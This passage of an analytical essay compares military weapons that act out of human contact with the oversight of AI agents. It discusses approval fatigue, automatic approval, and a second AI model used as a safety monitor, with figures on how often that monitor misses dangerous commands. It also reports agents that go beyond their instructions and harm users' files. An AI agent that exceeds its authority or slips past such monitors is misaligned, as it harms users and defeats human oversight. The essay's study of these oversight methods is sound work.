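# Communication-denied military autonomy as a precedent for overseeing autonomous AI agents

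## Weapons and AI agents that act out of human contact

Armed forces regularly use weapons, and send out officers, that nobody can reach once the operation has begun. Such operations are called communication-denied because jamming, distance, terrain, water or deliberate radio silence cuts the link to a human or makes it unreliable. Commanders therefore decide beforehand what the weapon or officer may do, where and for how long, and they review what happened afterwards. Companies have begun to use AI agents in a similar way. An AI agent is a system built on a general AI model that plans and takes many actions through software tools to complete a task. For example, an employee may start an agent in the evening, and nobody looks at its work until morning. The military practice is much older, so it may hold lessons for overseeing AI agents.

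### How a link fails

An operator who flies a drone from the ground depends on two radio streams, commands going out and pictures coming back. A jammer floods one of the receivers with noise on the same frequency until the receiver can no longer pick out the signal. Distance also weakens a signal, and hills and buildings block it. Beyond the horizon, the operator usually needs a relay, such as an aircraft or a satellite, which the enemy can also jam. Seawater absorbs most radio waves close to the surface, so a submarine at depth can receive only very low frequencies, which carry very little text. Radio silence is different because the crew chooses it. An enemy who detects a transmission can get a bearing on the transmitter, so a ship that wants to stay hidden keeps its transmitter off. Its crew then can't ask for orders, though they may still receive them.

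The Pentagon treats jamming and degraded communications as ordinary hazards. The glossary of its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), lists them as causes of failure alongside coding errors, decoys and human mistakes.

A weapon that needs a command at every step is useless once its communications are jammed, and the obvious remedy is to let it carry out some of those steps itself. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points to the war in Ukraine, where electronic warfare disrupts remotely piloted drones, and to a possible war in the Indo-Pacific, for which US forces are preparing on the assumption that communications will be unreliable. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the same rationale: lethal autonomous weapons could operate where jamming or distance might defeat traditional systems.

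Weapons vary considerably in how many targeting steps they can carry out on board. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a drone that circles in the air and then dives into its target). Earlier versions could keep pursuing a target after the data link dropped, but only a target already selected. The article also describes Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian strike on Russian airfields in June 2025. Operators chose the final target groups on their screens, and the quadcopters could adjust their flight path without a signal, rank the targets they saw and detonate on impact. Russia's V2U, which appeared in February 2025, reportedly carries out every step from perceiving a target to attacking it with no operator involved. Ukrainian intelligence called the V2U autonomous, a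 claim that deserves some caution because it comes from Russia's opponent in the war.

### The loop and the US definitions

Most public debate describes the human's role in terms of a loop, the cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to attack it, and attacking. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person's approval before it uses force. With a human on the loop, it goes ahead unless a supervisor stops it. With a human out of the loop, it acts after activation and nobody can step in.

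The Pentagon instead classifies weapons by who selects the target. Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, after activation, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Some of these weapons are operator-supervised, meaning an operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Its software may still track and rank those targets, time the shot and guide the missile in the last phase of its flight.

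Just Security roughly equates "in the loop" with the semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" with the operator-supervised one. The match is loose, since a semi-autonomous weapon may not stay under human control until impact. The Department of Defense counts "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous because a person chose the target, even though that person may have no way to call the missile back after launch.

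Whether a weapon is classed as autonomous therefore depends largely on what counts as a selected target. A specific target group is a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or flight of aircraft. A general class of targets, such as a model of tank, does not qualify. So a weapon sent against the tanks at a certain crossroads can be semi-autonomous, while a weapon sent to find and attack any tank of that model is autonomous, even if both run identical software.

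Just Security describes a case in which this distinction fails. A brigade launches a drone swarm against a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive doesn't settle whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If the swarm then attacks unlawfully, it is unclear how far the commander who approved the original target is responsible. The difficulty comes from the delay between the human's decision and the machine's action, and any system that acts on old instructions in a changing world will face it.

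A weapon's technical capability does not determine whether it counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous either. The Altius drones of Anduril, an American defence company, can carry out a whole mission by themselves, and the company has marketed them as having an operator on the loop. In a 2023 interview, however, its chief executive said that the operator makes the final decision on whether to attack. The drones could therefore be autonomous weapons but are used, by choice, as semi-autonomous ones. Such choices are hard for outsiders to check. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya that engaged convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator performs the strikes.

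### Appropriate levels of human judgment

US policy does not require a human in the loop, although officials and commentators often say it does. Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive for its 2023 edition, reports that the drafters deliberately left the phrase out of the document. The Department of Defense requires that commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) likewise interprets this to mean that a person must consider the conditions in which the weapon will operate and decide to deploy it, after which the weapon may act by itself. Human judgment covers how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not include manual control.

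Two of Horowitz's examples show how wide the standard is. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that the US Navy has deployed since 1980 to protect ships from missiles and aircraft, normally fires under a person's direct control. When more threats arrive than a person can track, the operator switches on an automatic mode, and the gun engages them by itself. People exercise judgment twice, when a commander authorises the system for the ship's defence and when the operator switches on the automatic mode. The other example is a hypothetical air-to-air missile with AI-enabled targeting, fired where there are no communications. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which then turns on its seeker, looks for a target and steers into it. Nobody can overrule it after launch. Horowitz thinks this also meets the standard, because accountable people made both decisions,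 as they do with today's radar-guided missiles.

He would rather drop talk of loops because he thinks it implies a continuous oversight of each shot that even conventional weapons lack, and confuses the operator's decision to fire with the commander's decision to authorise the mission. The US government has opposed the rival phrase "meaningful human control", used by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, on similar grounds. For nuclear weapons, however, the government committed in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to the President's decisions to start or end their use.

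Horowitz wants the armed forces to adopt autonomy faster, and his examples support that goal, but the text of the directive supports his reading. On that reading, the standard excludes very little. A gunner who can switch the Phalanx back to manual meets it, and so does a pilot who can no longer recall a missile. According to Just Security, "appropriate levels" has no formal or agreed definition, and in 2016 the US mission to the United Nations described the vagueness as deliberate, because the right level depends on the environment in which the weapon operates. The phrase alone would give the designer of an AI agent almost nothing to copy. The directive's firmer constraints are its rules on time and area and its approval process.

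Those rules may soon change. On 5 June 2026 the President signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated directive and ordered a review every year after that. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, still treated the directive's senior-level review as current on 23 September. The definitions given here come from the 2023 text.

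The terms also matter to AI companies. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, in Arms Control Today, reports that in February and March 2026 the Pentagon took coercive measures against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, after the company rejected contract changes that removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Claude is a general AI model, the kind that AI agents run on.

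### What an AI agent is

Most older software responds to an input and stops. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) describes an agent as software that calls tools, changes outside systems, keeps context between steps and pursues a goal through a long series of its own decisions.

In practice, an AI agent works in a cycle. The model receives a goal in ordinary language and a list of tools, which are functions that other software can carry out, such as searching a folder, running a database query or sending an email. The model produces a request to use one of them. The surrounding software checks whether the agent has permission, carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses to produce the next request. The cycle repeats until the model's output marks the task as done or some limit stops it. The model never accesses the database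 directly, and the agent can act only through the tools and account access rights that somebody has given it.

A company uses those access rights to set what an agent may do alone. Arora and colleagues propose three tiers, called autonomous, advisory and prohibited. The agent takes autonomous actions without human review, proposes advisory actions for a person to approve, and may never take prohibited actions, whatever its instructions. In their example of an agent that coordinates hospital discharges, reading a patient's chart is autonomous, drafting the consolidated discharge instructions for a clinician is advisory, and signing the discharge order is prohibited. In weapons terminology, the advisory tier puts a human in the loop. In the autonomous tier, a human is on the loop if somebody is watching and able to intervene, and out of the loop otherwise.

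How long an agent runs unattended depends partly on the model and partly on stop conditions, such as a deadline, a maximum number of attempts or a level of uncertainty at which the agent must hand back control. The hospital agent stops if missing chart data stays unresolved for two hours. Arora and colleagues regard "keep trying" as a design decision and the lack of a stop condition as a common source of runaway behaviour. They drew up their proposed scheme with advice from two experienced practitioners but have not yet tested it on working systems. In current practice, developers tend to bury such decisions in prompts and configuration files. In a survey that the paper cites, 25 of 30 deployed agents had no published internal safety evaluation and 23 had no third-party testing.

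Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 would not cover a software agent even if an army ran it, because the directive excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities and all systems that are not weapons. Any lesson it offers for software agents is therefore by analogy.

### Two invented cases

Two cases will serve to test the analogy. Both are inventions.

In a hypothetical case, a commander authorises a loitering munition to attack air-defence radars that are emitting within a 20-by-20-kilometre area for two hours. The munition flies to the area and listens for radar signals. If it detects one that matches its stored descriptions of air-defence radars, it dives into the source. Because the enemy is jamming communications, nobody can send the munition an order or see what it has found after launch. The commander has specified a class of target rather than a particular radar, so the munition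 is an autonomous weapon system in US terms. The Israeli Harpy, which could detect, attack and destroy radar emitters from the early 1990s, is a similar real weapon.

An engineer tells an agent to reorganise a company's customer database overnight and goes to bed. Over six hours the agent takes about 2,000 actions, or one every 11 seconds on average. It merges duplicate entries, moves records into new tables, rewrites addresses in a common format and deletes data that appears obsolete. Its account lets it read and change every customer record. Agents of late 2026 can do a job like this. The agent could phone the engineer at any point in the night, but it has no instruction to do so. If the engineer had stayed up to approve every action, at only half a minute each, the approvals would have taken almost 17 hours.

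In both cases, a person made one decision at the start and a machine made the rest. The munition operates in the easier environment. Horowitz suggests as a rule of thumb that autonomy is easier to imagine working on a "cleaner" battlefield, so it is better suited to targeting ships and aircraft than individual people. A radar is about as clean a target as war provides because its own signal identifies it. Customer records are more ambiguous, since two customers with the same name and street address may be one person entered twice or a father and son.

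Many people would not accept even the radar munition. The United Nations' New Agenda for Peace called for a treaty by 2026 to prohibit fully autonomous weapons, but governments have not concluded one and still disagree on how to define such weapons. Armed forces have nevertheless accepted weapons like the Harpy for more than thirty years because of what they set before launch and what they can check afterwards. Which of these measures would also work for the database agent?

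## Why no human is deciding: no link, no time or no attention

The answer depends on why no human is deciding, and the reason can be no link, no time or no attention. The commander of the radar munition can't reach it because the enemy is jamming the link. The operator of a Phalanx gun in automatic mode is on the same ship as the gun, but can't judge each of a dozen incoming missiles before one of them hits. The engineer can reach the database agent and could take until morning to answer its question, but is asleep. These cases are more useful kept separate. Discussions of autonomy often group them together because in each one a machine acts and nobody approves the action. No attention also covers people who are awake but approve actions without checking them.

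Each problem needs a different remedy. If there is no link, the armed forces can build a radio that is harder to jam, or settle everything that matters before launch, but a more alert commander won't help. If there is no time, even a perfect radio is no use, so they have to either slow the machine down or decide in advance what it may shoot at. If there is no attention, it may be enough to ask somebody a question and get them to think about it, although that is harder than it sounds.

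Of the three reasons, only the lack of a link is communication denial. Most AI agents call a model in a remote data centre at every step, so they generally can't run without a network connection. While an agent is running, it could usually send its user a question over the same network, but nobody is looking.

### The Patriot accidents of 2003

Real cases can combine all three. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen, with a crew at the controls both times. Patriot's software tracks flying objects and classifies them by flight profile and other characteristics. An operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked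 with Patriot for more than 35 years.

The first accident happened in Kuwait at 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the summary of the British inquiry, a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a new symbol appeared on the radar display, indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, was coming directly towards them. The system sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no answer. The crew had about one minute to decide, and fired. The object was an RAF Tornado descending towards its base with a faulty transponder that its crew believed was working.

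The Patriot crew had followed the rules of engagement, but the inquiry found fault with the software, the training and the communications link. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered models from around the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew talked to headquarters through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The inquiry thought a fuller picture would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

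The crew had a weak link and only a minute, but a minute is long enough to question a symbol if the crew is trained to do so and has something to check it against. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's own investigation attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found that the crew had acted within existing procedures, which raises doubts about the procedures.

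After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before any shot, so they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April a Patriot still shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, and there are two accounts of how it happened. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported Central Command's account, in which one battery mistook the plane for a missile and told the command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake. Each report made the other crews "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

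In Hawley's version, electromagnetic interference had produced a false missile track, and the tactical director at battalion level ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor's seeker found no missile where the track had been and picked up the F/A-18 instead.

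The two accounts differ on whether anyone meant to fire. In both, several people were involved between the software's error and the launch, and none corrected it. If Hawley is right, the added safeguard failed because the person operating it did not know, or forgot, what the machine would do next.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, explained why trust in the software was so misplaced. Patriot's designers had built its largely automatic procedure for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the system encountered only nine enemy ballistic missiles among some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. If the software mislabelled just one flight in 10,000, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and a crew that had learned to trust the label would shoot at all thirteen.

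Psychologists call this uncritical acceptance of a machine's output automation bias. The Board's remedy was more operator involvement and control. Hawley agrees that crews need to question the system, but doubts that people can do so reliably. An Army general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated, and that official demands for human control have often required little more than someone's presence at the console. Later tests support him at least partly. The Army changed its training after 2003, yet similar errors still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script.

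### Actions that finish before anyone can object

Burak Oktenli, in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that this kind of failure is a problem of authority. If a system acts by default unless a human on the loop objects, any action it completes before the human can intervene is, in practice, taken without authority, because the commander is answerable for a decision that he or she never made. Human supervision becomes a formality when the machine acts faster than the supervisor can respond, and an enemy can plan around it.

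Oktenli's argument is convincing where a supervisor's silence is supposed to count as consent, but it is too sweeping as a general rule. Nobody can review the radar munition's attack either, and nobody claims to be supervising it. Its authority comes from the commander's earlier order, which authorised attacks on emitting radars in that area for those two hours. The argument therefore applies to systems whose approval rests on a veto that nobody has time to use. It would also apply to a company that described its database agent as "overseen by an engineer" only because the engineer works there.

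One way to make the veto usable is to guarantee time for it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed in *Hands on the Trigger* (April 2026) that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that can't tolerate delay would be exempt. The five-second figure is based on research into how quickly people grasp a situation, including a study of drivers in automated cars. With less than about three seconds, people can't form even a minimal picture of the situation, and after about seven seconds, extra time adds little.

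The Patriot cases give weak support for the rule. The proposal states that the Patriot operator who shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds, and cites Hawley, but Hawley's report doesn't contain that figure. The British inquiry found that the crew had about one minute, twelve times the proposed minimum, and they still fired. Patriot's missile defence would also be an obvious candidate for the exemption.

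A five-second pause can help only when lack of time is the sole reason no human is deciding. The radar munition could wait five hours and still receive no order. For the database agent, pausing before each of 2,000 actions would add about 2.8 hours to the night's work, and the engineer would still be asleep. Americans for Responsible Innovation concedes that operators need training and a display that explains the machine's recommendation, as well as time. The better argument for its rule is that it makes human approval the norm and forces the armed forces to justify each exception, a benefit that doesn't depend on the pause being five seconds long.

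### How people supervise AI agents

Most of the evidence on agents comes from programming, and much of it from Anthropic, which can observe how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. For a long time the agent by default asked permission before it ran a command or changed a file. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, new users let the agent approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is a stretch of work between the user's instruction and the agent's next stop.)

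Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each step to watching, ready to step in. That is plausible for ordinary sessions, since the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. But it is weak evidence about a six-hour run, because even the longest one in a thousand turns lasted only around 45 minutes. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in an independent dataset of almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. The agents took about nine actions for every instruction. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns but pushed back in 45.7%, typically with a correction or a report that something had failed, so much of their supervision came after the agent had acted.

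When the agent did stop to ask permission, users approved 97% of its requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Yet users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented before starting work. Plans may deserve rejection more often than routine commands do, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless.

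The same article reports stronger evidence from an experiment. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent, and in each session replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that they were being evaluated but not on what. They stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. One reason for caution is that Anthropic published these results while making automatic approval its default. Another is that the testers were not risking their own data, so an engineer guarding a real customer database would probably do better. Still, the decline within sessions fits approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention because the requests keep coming.

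Survey evidence suggests that even developers who carefully review an agent's code often approve some of its actions without close review. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all agent-written code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to check requests less, and those who knew about security incidents were no more careful. These are self-reports from volunteers, but people have little reason to exaggerate their own negligence.

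Approval requests are part of the problem, because they can be too frequent or tell the user too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming users' files. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of prompts per session, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script may do anything. The radar display of the Patriot crew in Kuwait had the same defect, since it gave them a conclusion but little information to check it against. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, because it may only reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

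### The arithmetic of review

Reviewing the database agent's 2,000 actions at 30 seconds each would take about 16.7 hours, so keeping pace with its six hours of work would take almost three people working without a break. A single reviewer keeping that pace would have 10.8 seconds per action and would reach the fiftieth request after nine minutes. By the fiftieth request, the paid testers were missing about 95% of dangerous commands.

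Reducing the number of requests helps more than speeding up their review. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that a sandbox, a closed environment in which the agent may act freely, cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84%. The same reduction for the database would leave 320 requests, which the engineer could review in 2 hours and 40 minutes, but only while awake.

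Reviewing actions one at a time may also miss the harm. Oktenli points out that steps can each look permissible and still add up to something nobody would have allowed. For example, merging two customer records is harmless, but merging 600 pairs under a mistaken rule about what counts as a duplicate does serious damage, and a reviewer would best catch the mistake by checking the rule. This may be partly why users who approve commands with little scrutiny stop to argue about plans.

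### Three hard cases

Unlike a commander out of contact, the sleeping engineer can be reached by phone, and a deletion at 3 a.m. could just as well happen at 8 a.m. The engineer is left out only because nobody told the agent to call or to leave the deletions until morning. If the engineer boards a flight without internet access, the link is gone, although the deletions can still wait. If the agent is instead fighting off an intruder who is copying the customer records, waiting lets the copying continue, and waking somebody and explaining the situation may take too long. The reason no human is deciding therefore depends on the particular decision rather than on the agent, and it can change during the night.

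A second AI model that approves actions on the engineer's behalf is harder to classify. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model checks the riskier actions and blocks those it judges dangerous or unauthorised. In Anthropic's experiment, it stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and did no worse late in a session than early on. The testers caught only six of the commands it missed, so the two checks together would have stopped 943. On this evidence, the model does the checking that inattentive people don't. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that it is better than constantly asking humans for approval, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past it.

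Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier post, reports a test of the approving model on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. The model missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. A user who asks an agent to tidy up proposed code changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A second model can check an action against the principal's instructions, but it has to guess when they don't cover the action, and the human still hasn't decided anything.

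Agreement between two machines also proves little if they share a source of error, as the two Patriot batteries did when they confirmed each other's false missile detection. Anthropic tries to reduce this risk by hiding the agent's explanations from the approving model, so that they can't sway the approval. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

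Delegated approval also lets one person oversee many agents. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026), a team of agents rewrote six programs in another programming language and raised 125 problems that needed a decision. An agent standing in for the user settled 96 of them and passed on the other 29, which took the user about five minutes each, a comfortable load for one person.

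A supervisor runs out of time as the number of agents grows. A hundred agents working at the pace of the database agent would take 200,000 actions in six hours, or about nine every second. Even an alert supervisor with a perfect connection would not have time to review them all. If only 1% of the actions reached the supervisor, reviewing them at 30 seconds each would again take 16.7 hours. In six hours, the supervisor could review at most 720 actions, or 0.36% of the total, and each might come from a different job that the supervisor must first recall. More effort won't close that gap, so somebody has to decide before the agents start which actions they may take alone and which few a person should review.

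## Authority granted in advance

Armed forces grant advance authority in layers. The broadest rules cover a whole operation, and narrower orders adjust them for a stretch of airspace, a particular night or a single weapon.

### Rules of engagement

Rules of engagement are orders on when, where, against whom and how troops may use force. The law of war sets the outer limit, and governments often permit less than the law would, for example to keep a conflict from spreading. US forces distinguish two grounds for firing, conduct and status. Under the first, troops may defend themselves against anyone who attacks them or is clearly about to. Under the second, they may attack members of an enemy force that a competent authority has declared hostile, without waiting for those members to do anything threatening.

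Identifying a target by its status is much easier to delegate to a machine than judging intent. The radar munition can compare a signal with a stored description of an enemy radar, but it can't judge whether a pilot who turns towards a ship is attacking or lost. Somebody therefore has to translate the rules of engagement into things that a sensor can measure before launch. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), which former US Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work wrote for the think tank Center for a New American Security, states that only people can make the legal judgment. To make it validly, they need to know how the weapon will probably perform, what the target is and whether civilians are likely to be near it. If nobody can communicate with the weapon after launch, they have to predict all of this in advance.

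Following the rules doesn't guarantee the intended result. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an unintended engagement as any use of force against people or objects that the commander or operator did not mean to attack. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 followed its rules of engagement, but the shot was still an unintended engagement.

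### Weapons free, tight and hold

Air-defence crews have to decide quickly, so commanders give them a short order called the weapons control status. Under weapons free, a crew may fire at any aircraft it has not identified as friendly. Under weapons tight, it may fire only at aircraft it has identified as hostile. Under weapons hold, it may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order.

A crew may shoot down an unidentified aircraft under weapons free but not under weapons tight. A commander who expects a heavy raid and has no friendly aircraft in the air may accept weapons free. When friendly aircraft are returning to base, weapons tight protects those with broken transponders, unless they are mislabelled as hostile. Weapons tight might not have saved the Tornado, because Patriot's software had positively labelled it as an enemy missile.

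Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, a senior air-defence commander may delegate authority over the weapons control status down to the tactical level. The commander may also delegate authority over warning conditions, which state how likely an attack is, and fire control orders, which direct particular engagements. All three assume working communications, and a crew that loses its radio can't learn that friendly aircraft are now on their way home.

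### Areas cleared for attack

A commander can also clear an area, often called a kill box, for attack. If the commander has good reason to believe that no friendly troops or civilians are inside, a weapon needs less information about each object it finds there before attacking. *Joint Publication 3-01*, the US doctrine for countering air and missile threats, defines comparable weapon engagement zones for air defence.

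Designers usually combine an area with a library of approved targets, which holds descriptions that the weapon compares with what its sensors detect. The weapon does not attack an object that matches nothing in the library. According to CNAS, the LOCAAS, a small American loitering weapon designed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers, could fly up to 70 miles and search a kill box of 62 square miles. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high. The invented radar munition has a kill box about two and a half times as large, but its targets are easier to identify because a radar emits a signal the weapon can detect, while a missile launcher can look like a lorry.

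The CAPTOR mine of 1979 shows how well an area and a target library can work together. The US Navy anchored it in deep water, where its sonar ignored surface ships and listened for submarines. If it detected a hostile one, it released a torpedo. Work rates the risk of an unintended engagement as extremely low. There were no civilian objects at that depth, and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were and kept away. The mine did not need fine judgment because almost nothing there except a hostile submarine could match its target description.

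### The pre-set rules of Aegis

Aegis, which the US Navy introduced in the 1980s, connects a warship's radar, computers and missiles. Its crews can write engagement rules, called doctrine statements, in advance. Each has the form "if a track meets these conditions, then do this". The conditions can include speed, altitude, distance, heading and identification, and the response can range from alerting an operator to firing. In the most automatic setting, the system fires at any track that satisfies an active statement unless somebody stops it.

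The real values are secret, but an invented statement might let Aegis fire at anything that flies below 100 metres, approaches the ship at more than 250 metres a second, is within 20 kilometres and returns no friendly signal. A sea-skimming missile would meet all four conditions, but an airliner at cruising altitude would fail the first, even if its transponder were broken. The captain uses judgment when approving the statement and again when activating it, possibly hours before any missile appears.

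Operators can quickly take back control from the automatic mode, which CNAS considers especially important when friendly aircraft are in the area. Human control also has dangers. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Work attributes the mistake to commanders overloaded by simultaneous threats from aircraft and gunboats, and suggests that better automation might have prevented it. That suggestion is speculative, and Work favours more autonomy, but the case is a good reason not to assume that returning control to humans is always safer.

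### What counts as a specific target group

The Pentagon's directive distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by whether a person chooses the target before activating the weapon or the weapon chooses it afterwards. A person who chooses a specific target group beforehand still leaves the weapon some choice. The CBU-105, which US forces used in Iraq in 2003, is an air-dropped dispenser that guides itself over a group of vehicles and releases 40 small munitions called skeets. Each skeet finds and attacks an armoured vehicle by itself, ideally within an area of about 1,500 by 500 feet. Nobody chooses which vehicle a given skeet hits, and some readers of the directive have concluded that such weapons breach it. Work replies that the text explicitly allows operators to select groups, and that approving every skeet's target would take 40 operators, each with only seconds to decide.

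It is less clear how tight a group must be. As Just Security observes, the directive's examples all use the word "particular", which suggests that "any armored vehicle" or "any hostile soldier" would be too broad, but the Pentagon has set no measure of size, spacing or number. The article calls for one in the update that the White House ordered in June 2026.

*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points out that software increasingly combines sensor data and selects targets before anyone aims a weapon. An officer who clicks to accept the tank formation that the software proposes has selected it as the directive uses the word, even with little thought. CSIS therefore wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the targeting software as well. This makes sense, because a rule that depends on human selection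 needs some test of whether a human selected anything.

Some missiles find their target only after launch. The Department of Defense still counts these "fire and forget" weapons as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that "maximize the probability" that the seeker, the missile's own sensor, will detect only the selected targets when it switches on. The space the seeker covers at that moment is called its acquisition basket.

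Suppose a crew fires a missile at a warship 60 kilometres away. At 250 metres a second, the missile takes four minutes to get there, and a ship at 30 knots can move 3.7 kilometres in that time. The missile flies most of the way with its seeker off, then switches it on to search within 4 kilometres of the warship's last known position. The warship will still be in that area. A freighter that started 10 kilometres from the warship can have come no closer than 6.3 kilometres to that position, so the seeker won't detect it. If the crew fires from 120 kilometres, each ship can move 7.4 kilometres, so the warship may have left the search area and the freighter may have entered it. The crew chose the same ship in both cases, but on the longer flight they can't rely on the missile to attack that ship.

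### Four kinds of bound

All of these orders and settings combine four kinds of bound. A bound on objects limits what a system may act on, and a bound on actions limits what it may do to those objects. A bound on conditions limits when, where and in what other circumstances it may act. A bound on purpose limits what the action may be for. The two invented cases could have the following bounds.

| Bound on | Radar munition | Database agent |
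|---|---|---|
| Objects | Signals that match stored air-defence radars | Customer records, but not invoices |
| Actions | Dive into the source and detonate | Read, merge, move and reformat, but not delete |
| Conditions | Inside the box, within two hours, while the radar is emitting | Only after a successful backup |
| Purpose | Open a route for friendly aircraft | Make customer records accurate and easy to find |

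Software can check the first three fairly directly. Purpose is harder to check because no sensor detects it, and armed forces mostly leave that check to people. For example, the Pentagon exempts certain supervised autonomous weapons from its senior-level review if they defend a base or a crewed ship against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. A gun exempted on those grounds would work equally well for hunting vehicles inland, which the exemption doesn't cover, so officials have to notice the change of purpose.

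### Permissions for an AI agent

An engineer sets an agent's bounds mainly through tool permissions. The software around the model can carry out some requests immediately, refuse others and hold the rest for a person's approval, much like the autonomous, prohibited and advisory tiers that Arora and colleagues propose. This check runs outside the model, so nothing the model writes can change the result unless a tool lets the agent edit its own permissions. The database can enforce a second set of limits. If the agent's account doesn't have permission to delete records, a deletion request returns an error.

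The designer must also decide what happens to a request that appears on no list. Under a default-deny rule, the software refuses it. Weapons tight and the target library work the same way, since anything not explicitly approved is off limits.

A list of tool names is usually too coarse to define an agent's authority. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) describes an action by its operation, object, content, acting role, tool and time. In its examples, an agent may be allowed to draft a paragraph but not email it, reserve a fare but not buy the ticket, or isolate an infected computer but not erase its data.

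In one worked example, an agent receives a request to rebook an employee's trip after a meeting has moved. The agent may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin class stays the same and the fare rises by no more than 200. It must use the current travel policy and airline data less than 15 minutes old. Within those limits, it may reserve a fare and draft a notification, but it releases the reservation if nobody approves the purchase. It must always refer international trips to a person.

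### The delegation envelope

Armesto and Kolb call the set of actions that an agent may take without asking its delegation envelope. In simplified notation, their definition is

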